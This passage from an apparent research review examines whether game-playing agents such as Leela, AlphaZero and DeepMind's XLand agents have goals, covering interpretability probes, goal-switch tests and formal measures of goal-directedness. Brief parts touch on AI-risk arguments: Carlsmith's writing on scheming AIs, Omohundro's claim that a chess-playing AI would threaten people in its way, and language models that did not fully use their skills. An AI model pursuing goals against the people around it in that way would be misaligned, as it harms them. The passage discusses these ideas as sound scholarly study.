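Lookahead does not always determine the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would have chosen if stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move if stopped at an earlier layer, but the full network chose a different move. Using similar criteria, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

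The look-ahead mechanisms worked normally in the failed puzzles. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favour safe features of a position, such as a protected king, over aggressive ones. When they pushed the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. Pushing towards aggression is bound to help in a collection full of sacrifices, so this result doesn't show that the change would improve the network's play overall. The last layers greatly improve play in general, raising the rating from about 1,080 after 11 layers to about 2,270 for the full network.

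Safe moves usually go along with winning, but here a learned preference for them overrode a winning line. Yet in 97% of the failed puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move played, so a search that compared just those two moves would nearly always have chosen correctly.

### Planning or a very large set of patterns

A sceptic can say that these networks do not plan and have only learned a huge number of patterns. A chess network might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 is good when a rook can reach the h-file, without calculating the moves that follow.

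Strong play does not rule out pattern recognition. Ruoss and colleagues point out that memorising chess positions is futile even at a large scale, but a pattern can cover many positions that the network has never seen. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* gives an example from its own network, which advances a pawn to trap a white rook when White has a pawn on b2, but not when that pawn is missing. The network could be calculating or recognising a very precise pattern.

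The 92% probe accuracy also doesn't prove that the network looks ahead. If it recognised the knight sacrifice and the rook's checkmate as one familiar combination, it could represent both moves without deriving one from the other. Jenner and colleagues also chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

The experiments on attention heads are harder to explain with stored combinations, because the network uses information about where a rook could go from a square it has not yet reached. Cruz found that the head carrying information back from the player's second move also carries it back from later moves when the squares follow a similar pattern, which suggests a general procedure. But the head's role depends heavily on the type of puzzle and is greater when checkmate is near. Cruz concludes that the evidence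 cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

The case for planning is much stronger in Sokoban, because researchers can follow a route inside the network as it grows, hits a wall and disappears, and can identify the weights responsible. The network builds routes for layouts it has never seen by repeatedly applying and combining a small number of these weights, each of which could be described as a pattern such as "if a box is moving right, continue right". This supports Paul Christiano's point that habits and reasoning may not be as different as they sound.

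The chess studies provide less evidence about goals than the Sokoban studies do, because looking ahead helps a network win pieces as well as games, and even a sacrifice may win back more material than it gives up. Researchers could learn more by giving a network puzzles in which one line wins the queen and another gives checkmate, and recording which line it represents most strongly before it moves.

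## XLand agents trained on very many games

XLand, a three-dimensional game world that DeepMind built in 2021, lets researchers give an agent a different goal and see whether its play changes. The goal differs from game to game, and the agent receives it as an input along with its view of the world. Researchers could not run this test on the chess or Sokoban networks, because each had a single training objective. Training in XLand was also much broader than in Capture the Flag, because what earned a reward varied as well as the maps and the players.

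### Goals written as relations

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a game and a set of co-players. A program generates each world from floors at different heights, ramps, and movable objects in three colours and four shapes. Players see the world in first person and can carry objects. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object in place or briefly removes an object or player from the world.

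The game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as being near something, holding it, seeing it or standing on a particular floor. For example, an agent might have to hold the purple sphere while near the yellow sphere, or else be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. This goal uses four relations, each worth 1 when true and 0 when false:

- φ₁: the agent is holding the purple sphere.
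- φ₂: the agent is near the yellow sphere.
- φ₃: the agent sees the opponent.
- φ₄: the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere.

The reward at each step is

r = max[min(φ₁, φ₂), min(φ₂, φ₃, φ₄)]

Each minimum is 1 only if all its relations are true, and the maximum is 1 if either option succeeds. Suppose the agent stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere and watches an opponent who is also empty-handed. Then r = max(0, 1) = 1. If the opponent picks up the yellow sphere, r drops to 0.

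A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent's score is the number of steps for which its goal holds. The agent's policy receives neither the reward nor the other players' goals, so it has to infer from its observations whether it has succeeded.

### Tasks of the right difficulty

Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn much from. Before an agent trained on a proposed task, the agent and a player making random moves each tried it ten times. The agent trained on the task only if it seldom scored very high and usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. Population training adjusted the thresholds. There were five generations of agents, and each one after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation.

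By DeepMind's account, each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds.

Stooke and colleagues measured how much parts of the method contributed, using the score that an agent reached on at least 90% of test tasks. Switching off population training lowered this score by about 20%, and also using a simpler network lowered it by about another 30%. Removing task selection lowered the score by about 65%. A vast supply of tasks was therefore not enough without a way to choose among them. But all these agents drew on the same supply, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with fewer tasks.

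### Games the agents had never played

The main test set had 11,746 tasks. None of their games had appeared in training, even with the objects' colours swapped. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks. Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible for people too, usually because they required forcing an opponent to hold an object or stand on a certain floor.

"Some reward" can mean reward on a single step out of 900, so the 95% figure measures the range of tasks the agent could handle but not how well it did on them. A stricter measure compares the agent's score with the best score that the researchers' trained agents could achieve. The final agent reached at least 82% of that best score on 90% of the test tasks.

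The researchers also made 42 tasks by hand, many of them very unlike anything in training. The agent earned some reward in 36. One task was a version of Capture the Flag with cubes as flags, which no XLand agent had trained on. The fourth-generation agent often got lost on the way back to its base, but the fifth-generation agent usually brought the cube back.

The agent earned no reward in the other six tasks. Three required it to steer another player, for example by leading a follower to a certain floor. Two required it to use objects to climb to a higher floor or cross a wide gap. In the last, it could see the cube it had to reach but could not walk straight to it.

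These look like capability failures. In the gap tasks, the agent fell into the chasm and could not get out. No training world had contained a place without an exit. After 30 minutes of extra training on the easier of the two tasks about leading a player, the agent earned reward consistently.

Some of the successes involved luck. In a world without ramps, the agent had to get near a pyramid on a higher floor. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab there and walked up it. In another task, it shuffled three cubes for about 50 seconds and stopped once they were in the right arrangement. DeepMind cautions that such behaviour often looks accidental and that intentions are hard to determine. But the agent's goal, unlike chance, explains why it froze that slab and stopped at that arrangement. This fits Rohin Shah's test, in which a goal helps predict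 what an agent will do in new circumstances.

The network also appears to represent whether the agent is currently satisfying its goal. Stooke and colleagues could tell this from its activations with at least 80% accuracy, although the policy never received the reward as an input.

### A different goal in the same world

Unlike AlphaZero, an XLand agent receives its goal as an input, so researchers can change the goal while keeping the network, the world and the position of every object the same. If the agent's behaviour changes to suit the new goal, that input is guiding what it does.

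Stooke and colleagues ran this test on 500 tasks in which each goal was a single relation and the other players did nothing. The agent had one goal for 450 steps and then a different one for 900, although its goal had never changed during a game in training. For comparison, they repeated the test but wiped the agent's memory at the switch, as if a new game had begun. The agent scored almost exactly as well with its memory intact, so the old goal had no noticeable influence on what it did next.

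The mouse that always walked to the upper right corner would fail such a test. In XLand's training, a fixed aim like that would have lost an agent much of its reward. Suppose that the goal in each game is to reach one of nine objects, chosen at random. An agent that always went to the purple sphere would succeed in only one game out of nine. By contrast, in the CoinRun example with random coins in 2% of levels, an agent that always went right lost only 0.8% of the reward.

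XLand also separated colour and shape, which the yellow gem experiment had left together in training. Every test world contained one object of each combination of colour and shape, and the training worlds came from a similar process. An agent that looked only for something yellow, or only for a sphere, would often have gone to the wrong object.

The network's design may help the agent respond to a new goal. The network's memory stores what the agent has seen but doesn't receive the goal. A later part of the network, called goal attention, uses the goal to pick out the relevant information. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent reacts so easily to a new goal because of this separation. They report no tests of goal switches with the simpler network from their ablation, so we can't tell whether varied goals in training would have been enough on their own.

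Goal attention also estimates the value of each option in a goal separately. In one game, the agent could put a black pyramid either on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. It first headed for the floor. When the sphere came into view, the agent's value estimate for that option rose sharply, and it took the pyramid to the sphere. The CoinRun agent's value estimates did not depend on the coin at all.

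Agents that switch goals successfully may still be pursuing narrower proxies for those goals. The XLand agents tended to tag any player holding an object that mattered to the agents' goal, whatever that player was trying to do. This would be a mistake if the player were a partner carrying the object to the right place. Games with such partners could show whether the agents stop tagging when it works against their goal.

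### Working out hidden rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules to XLand that transform objects. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The game can hide some or all of these rules from the player. In one hand-made task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one at first. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it.

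DeepMind's Adaptive Agent gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial but the agent's memory does not, so it can use what it found out in earlier trials. Its network's weights stay the same throughout.

On more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, the agent scored higher in its last trial when it was given more trials. It also improved about as quickly as people did on 30 hand-made tasks, although the people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that the agent could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Situations that call for this kind of tool use are extremely rare in XLand.

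When the Adaptive Agent fails its first trial but succeeds later, this suggests that it lacked information at first, not that it was pursuing the wrong goal. The agent is told its goal and may only need to discover the rules, whereas MuZero in the Meta-World tests had to discover which movement earned a reward.

### More tasks, larger networks and longer memories

Bauer and colleagues varied the training tasks and the agent's design. The table shows how each change affected scores on new tasks.

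| What they varied | Settings | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of available tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher scores with more tasks, especially for a larger network |
| Complexity of the tasks | Two equally large sets, one simpler | Simple tasks limited the benefit of a larger network |
| Network size | 6 to 265 million parameters in the main part | Larger networks did better, especially with many trials |
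| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories did better, especially with many trials |
| Type of memory | Recurrent, recurrent with attention, or transformer | The transformer did best, and attention gave the recurrent network most of the same benefit |
| Task selection | Random, filtered by difficulty, or chosen for high estimated regret | Both kinds of selection did much better than random, and regret did best |

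The larger set of tasks combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, and the smaller one 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. Because both numbers changed, the comparison can't show whether the extra worlds or the extra games mattered more. The larger set helped most on the tasks where agents did worst. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to fitting a small set of tasks too closely, which would explain why large networks gained more from the extra variety.

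Another experiment shows how much the benefit of a design can depend on training. Agents trained with at most 6 trials per task stopped improving after about 13 trials. Agents trained with up to 24 kept improving for longer, and a longer memory helped them further. The longer memory did not help the agents trained with at most 6 trials, since their training had given them no reason to use it.

The largest network also needed more than varied tasks to train well. When it learned from scratch, it did much worse than a network less than a tenth of its size. It outperformed that network only when it partly imitated a small network for the first 4 billion frames of training.

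These experiments measured reward, so they mainly show what made the agents more skilled at new tasks. They don't show whether an agent trained on fewer tasks would have followed a changed goal less reliably. Researchers could test this by repeating the goal switch with agents trained on different numbers of goals.

### Unseen commercial games

More recent agents have transferred their skills to games made for people. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent trained on the open-world game *Genshin Impact*. With no further training, it finished a 100-minute mission in *Wuthering Waves* and the five-hour opening chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*. Finishing tasks this long requires an agent to keep making progress through many unfamiliar situations.

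The agent in *NitroGen* (2026) learned from 40,000 hours of video of people playing more than 1,000 games. In games it had not seen, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. Because it learned by imitating players rather than from reward, any consistency in its aims may come from the people it copied.

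## Whether consistent winning amounts to having a goal

Unlike the XLand agents, AlphaZero, MuZero and the Capture the Flag agents did not receive a goal that researchers could change. The main reason to say they play to win is that they kept winning in unfamiliar positions and on unfamiliar maps, and people disagree about whether that is enough.

Some hold that consistent winning is enough to count as having a goal, as long as assuming the goal lets us predict what the agent will do. Others want evidence from inside the network. Still others say that even a perfect chess program isn't trying to win, because it never does anything to win except make legal moves.

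### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's strategies for explaining what a system does. Taking the physical stance means predicting the system's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and working out what such an agent would do. On Dennett's view, the intentional stance is justified whenever it predicts well.

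The intentional stance works badly for a falling stone, because saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For AlphaGo's policy network, a mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. Orseau and colleagues make this point about the network playing without tree search, so on their account the intentional stance can apply even to a purely reactive system.

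An observer can't predict the network's next move from those few words, though. That would require knowing which moves help to win, and so being about as good at Go as the network. A weaker observer can predict only that the network will usually win, which makes it tempting to equate having a goal with achieving it.

adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, objects to this. AlphaGo would consistently lose to AlphaZero, but it would not stop playing to win just because it had met a stronger opponent. The blogger proposes to measure "focus" instead. Take a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce with that reward, including half-trained ones. A system's focus is high if its policy is close to any policy in this set. A weak player who plays like a half-trained program would therefore count as fully focused on winning.

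The blogger and several readers pointed out gaps in the definition. Unless it requires a minimum training time, every policy is in the set. Joe Collman noted that an agent that only ever fetches bananas would count as fully focused on the goal "fetch bananas or beat me at chess", and suggested defining a goal across many environments, including one with no bananas and a checkmate available in one move. Rohin Shah objected that someone who likes sweet things may bite into an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A policy trained on every situation would have avoided the fruit, so the measure would penalise the person for ignorance.

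Shah also warns about the predictive view in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. We may say that an agent pursues a goal because this predicts its behaviour precisely, or only because we know too little about the agent to have a better model. For example, assuming that KataGo plays to win gives good predictions until an opponent uses the known attack. After that, knowing how KataGo was trained gives better predictions.

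### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then compares two explanations. One is a mixture of devices, which are fixed rules for turning inputs into outputs. The other is a mixture of agents, each of which has a goal and usually takes the best action to achieve it.

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

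Here d is a device, u is a goal, and π_u is the policy of an agent that pursues u and sometimes makes mistakes. Each w is the weight that the observer gives to a device or goal in advance. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The researchers tried this on a system that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible fixed rules.

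The table shows how badly each mixture explained five paths. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of a path's probability, so lower is better.

| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
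| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path the gap is 6.85, so the agent explanation is about 940 times (e^6.85) as probable as the device explanation. The slow path took almost twice as many steps as necessary, but it also looks like an agent's because the difficulty of reaching that balloon outweighed the detours.

On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the observer considered agents that can change their goal, the agents scored 30.30 and the devices 64.49, where a lower score means a better fit. Without such agents, the agent score rose to 92.14, and the path looked like a device's. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective.

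On this test, the mouse that always went to the upper right corner would probably look like an agent, provided the possible goals include that corner. The CoinRun agent would probably look more like a device.

The calculation also ignores the computing time that planning takes. An agent's description consists only of its goal, and the observer works out the best actions. But a device could contain a planner too, so if computing time isn't counted, every agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed amount to the description's length. Penalizing devices for computing time makes the two distinguishable again, but it may also make everything look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this by giving agents a lower prior weight.

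### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with random guessing. They express the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects. These policies represent agents that pursue U with every degree of skill. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever of them best predicts the real agent:

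MEG_U(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π_U(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The real agent follows π, and π_U is one of the predicting policies. D is the agent's decision in situation s, and n is the number of options it has. The sum runs over all its decisions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, the cheese is on one side, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predicting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour equally well.

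Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence of having that goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies on a small grid and gradually enlarged the goal area. The MEG for that goal fell because more policies would have done well at it. The score stayed higher when an algorithm could search for the best-fitting utility function, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those squares. By the same reasoning, beating an opponent who loses to almost any sensible play is weak evidence that a chess program plays to win.

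The measure covers only situations in which the agent has been observed, so a goal and a proxy that always coincide in those situations get the same MEG. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might distinguish true goals from those that only happen to fit the agent's behaviour, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

The choice of what to measure also affects the score. If the possible goals include an agent's own actions, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score, because doing exactly what it did counts as a goal. An agent that reliably walks to a corner may seem to have no goal if nobody thinks to measure whether it gets there.

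According to one of the paper's theorems, if an agent's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate result, the agent's MEG for the intermediate result is at least as high as its MEG for the outcome. In Capture the Flag, the players' decisions affect who wins only through the final number of captures on each side, so even an agent that cared solely about winning would score at least as high for goals defined by the number of captures as for winning. A high score for those goals would therefore not show that the For The Win agents wanted captures for their own sake.

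### Winning less often than skill allows

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures for failing to separate an agent's goal-directedness from its capabilities. They ask how fully an agent uses the skills it has:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π_c] − E[R_π₀])

R is the result, π is the agent's actual policy and π₀ is a policy that chooses at random. The maximum is over all policies with the agent's level of skill, c. An agent that makes full use of its skill scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

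Suppose a chess player plays many games against a weak opponent, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Random moves would win 2% of the games. In separate tests, the player reaches a winning position 80% of the time when that is the only task, and wins from such a position 90% of the time. By combining these skills, the player could win 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of full games, but actually wins 54%.

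GD = (0.54 − 0.02) / (0.72 − 0.02) ≈ 0.74

A weaker player reaches a winning position 40% of the time and wins from 55% of those positions, so it could win 22% of full games. If it does win 22%, its score is (0.22 − 0.02) / (0.22 − 0.02) = 1. It wins far less often than the stronger player but makes full use of its skill. Similarly, AlphaGo could lose every game to AlphaZero and still be fully goal-directed.

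The example assumes that the winning positions in the second test are as hard as the ones the player reaches in real games. It also assumes that the player tries hard in the separate tests, since someone who never tries would just look unskilled. A score of 0.74 also doesn't explain the missing wins. The player might lose concentration in long games or prefer beautiful sacrifices to safe wins.

Everitt and colleagues used the measure on language models in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a similar task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure more often, and carried on without doing so. Most models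 did not fully use their skills. Their ranking was roughly the same in all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property of a model.

Skills are harder to measure in a game-playing agent than in one that can be given instructions. An experimenter can start AlphaZero in a winning endgame and see how often it wins. But no starting position will show how well the corner-walking mouse could reach cheese in the lower left, because the mouse never tries. The experimenter would have to estimate that skill from the routes the mouse takes to its usual corner.

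### Whether anyone can measure it objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness has no objective measure. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model.

Rajcic and Søgaard first describe cases in which the behavioural measures fail. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese does no better than one wandering at random, and MEG is 0 for both. They accept that taking skill into account, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help in some such cases, but here no policy does better than chance, so the formula divides zero by zero. A maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues likewise caution that an agent may be goal-directed even when there is no evidence that it is.

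A more general objection is that any goal can be described more or less specifically. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide between such descriptions.

Experiments can decide between two descriptions of an agent's goal when the descriptions predict different behaviour. AlphaGo gave up points without getting anything in return when it was ahead, so it was not trying to win by as much as possible. Experiments can't show which description is right when both predict the same behaviour in every test, as "capture more flags" and "win" did in Capture the Flag. We can still rule out some descriptions without knowing exactly which one is right.

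Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG models a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. If two mice each base their moves on what they expect the other to do, as players do in chess and Go, the calculations soon become too large. An experimenter can avoid this by using an opponent that never changes its strategy, but then the score holds only for that opponent. KataGo's losses show how much the choice of opponent can matter.

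The two sides disagree less than the title of the paper suggests. Orseau and colleagues treat their result as relative to an observer, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. An observer has to choose which goals to test, but the agent's behavior determines the result. For example, anyone who predicted that the CoinRun agent would go back for a coin it had passed was wrong, whichever formal model they preferred.

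### Evidence inside the network

Two agents can behave identically in every test so far and still differ in the next one. One may represent its goal while the other only has a set of suitable reactions. The best reason to examine their networks is that doing so might reveal this difference before their behaviour does. MacDermott and colleagues agree that reverse-engineering a network could show what it pursues, in a way that holds up out of distribution. Work on the Sokoban agents, whose networks build routes from boxes to targets, has come closest to this so far.

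However, requiring an internal representation of the goal would exclude some agents that the predictive view includes. *Goal directedness*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes implicit goal-directedness, in which an agent reliably brings about a certain state without representing it as a goal. It gives simple reinforcement learning agents as a possible example.

Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about internal evidence too. Different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the network. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even if all it represents is something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. Another network, trained to tell from the weights which task each had learned, did no better than chance.

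This is evidence against a general-purpose goal detector that works on raw weights. It has less bearing on studies such as the Sokoban work, in which researchers read a single agent's activations during play.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine both kinds of evidence. Their method, for an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid, includes these steps:

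- Rotate or reflect the grid, or swap the start and the goal. The task is equally hard afterwards, so an agent that pursues the goal should do equally well.
- Add an object that looks useful but isn't, such as a key when there is no door, and see whether it attracts the agent.
- Train a probe to read from the network's activations where it represents itself, the goal and the walls.
- Work out the best moves on this decoded map, and check whether the agent's mistakes on the real grid would have been correct there.

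If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the map that a probe decodes from the agent, this suggests that the agent had a false belief, not that it lacked the goal. Comparing the two maps therefore partly answers the worry that behavioural tests confuse goals with abilities. The comparison works only if the probe is accurate, because probe errors can look like false beliefs.

Parts of the method would work for chess. An experimenter could mirror a position from left to right, which changes nothing important as long as neither side can still castle. If a program found the winning move in one version but not the other, a gap in its skill would be the cause, since its goal would be the same in both.

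### Clean and messy goals

A network may pursue a goal without containing it as a separate part. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" when a system can be divided into a goal and an engine that pursues it. The engine includes the system's knowledge of the world and its ability to work out how to achieve things. If the goal changed, the same engine would pursue the new one. In "messy" goal-directedness, a tangle of impulses and rules of thumb produces the goal-like behaviour, with no clear line between what the system wants, what it believes and what it can do.

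Carlsmith relates messiness to brittleness. A system is "sphex-ish", after a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine, if it seems to pursue a goal but stops when its circumstances change slightly. This is a matter of degree, and Carlsmith suspects people are somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie as they pass the jar without deciding to.

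A bond trader who relies on good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules might fail with cryptocurrency. Carlsmith therefore expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning, and pressure to act quickly in a limited range of environments to favour rules of thumb. AlphaStar is an in-between case, because it adapts to some changes in ways that reliably help it win but is brittle in other ways.

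AlphaZero's goal seems easier to separate from the rest of the system than AlphaStar's, because its search contains the rule for winning as a separate piece of code. The goal is harder to separate within AlphaZero's network. A value estimate of 0.4 combines a standard for what counts as a good result with a forecast of how the game will go, and nobody can replace the standard while keeping the forecast. The Capture the Flag agents had a separate table of rewards during training, but the finished network contains no such table. The goal is easier to separate in the XLand agents, since they can apply the same skills to whichever goal they receive.

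Messiness also complicates Everitt and colleagues' measure, which has to separate skill from the use of skill. Carlsmith imagines two equally fit and intelligent workers on a factory farm, one who loves the work and one who cares deeply about animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities. The animal lover will probably do the job worse, even while trying hard, because the compassion that motivates them also interferes with the work. It is hard to say whether this worker lacks skill or fails to use it.

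### A goal confined to one game

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a LessWrong post, argues that a program trained to win at chess is not trying to win. The blogger accepts that the program optimises winning, or some proxy for it, among valid chess moves. But the program doesn't object when an opponent makes an illegal move, look for more games to win, or bait weaker opponents into making mistakes. The blogger argues that a deeper network or longer training would not change this, because training never rewards such behaviour.

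Many different utility functions rank the same chess moves highest. Only a few would amount to trying to win in the wider world, and the blogger sees nothing in chess training that would select those few. Any part of the network that dealt with the wider world would be wasted, since it could have been used for chess. The blogger says that a system has a goal if its utility function has a simple description. "Trying to win" describes the program's moves very well but poorly describes what it does in the world as a whole.

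Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) summarises and criticises Stephen Omohundro's argument that a computer whose goal is to win at chess threatens anything in the way of that goal, including people. The LessWrong post responds to *The Problem*, in which MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour.

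A MIRI staff member who worked on *The Problem* replied that the chess example is meant only to counter the view that AI could never pursue a goal over a long period, since chess programs do so for the length of a game. The staff member said that chess programs do have goals, and that they are safe because they can do so few things that someone could list and check all their possible outputs in advance. The blogger answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs. A language model trained to play chess could write anything, but the blogger believes it would not acquire a desire to win. The post gives no experimental evidence for this.

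Some of the blogger's examples are weak evidence about whether AlphaZero has a goal. AlphaZero receives only the state of the game and can only choose a move, so it can't notice or respond if someone overturns the table. A person playing chess by post can't react to anything the letters leave out either, and may still badly want to win. The blogger also finds it odd to say the program is trying to win when it gets no reward after training, but the maze mouse kept heading for its corner without further reward, and AlphaZero's search still counts checkmate as a win.

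A thought experiment can test whether AlphaZero's goal is narrow only because it lacks options. Suppose an experimenter adds a button to chess that makes the opponent forfeit, writes it into AlphaZero's coded rules and gives it a small prior. As in the earlier example of a changed stalemate rule, the search would score the button as a win once a simulation tried it, and would soon choose it over any ordinary move that is less certain to win. Without search, the same network would still choose moves by its priors, so it would rarely choose the button until further training rewarded it. The scope of the searching program's goal therefore depends on which options and results its rules describe.

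The real world does not come with coded rules, so a program that could act in it would have to learn which outcomes to value. The blogger argues convincingly that chess training doesn't determine how the goal of winning would extend to bribery or broken rules. A chess program has neither the goal of winning by any means nor the goal of winning fairly, because its training never distinguished the two. A program trained on a wider range of situations could acquire a wider goal, but which goal it acquired would depend on that training.

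The example of baiting weak opponents is harder to dismiss, because setting a trap takes only legal moves. AlphaZero uses the same network to predict both sides' moves, so it evaluates a position as if its opponent were as good as it is. It has little reason to choose a trap that a beginner would fall into but an equal would see. "Play the move that works best against an equal" may therefore describe its goal better than "win this game". In self-play, both goals always favor the same moves. An experimenter could test which description fits better by giving AlphaZero lost positions against a weak opponent and counting how often it sets a trap that would give it a real chance to win.
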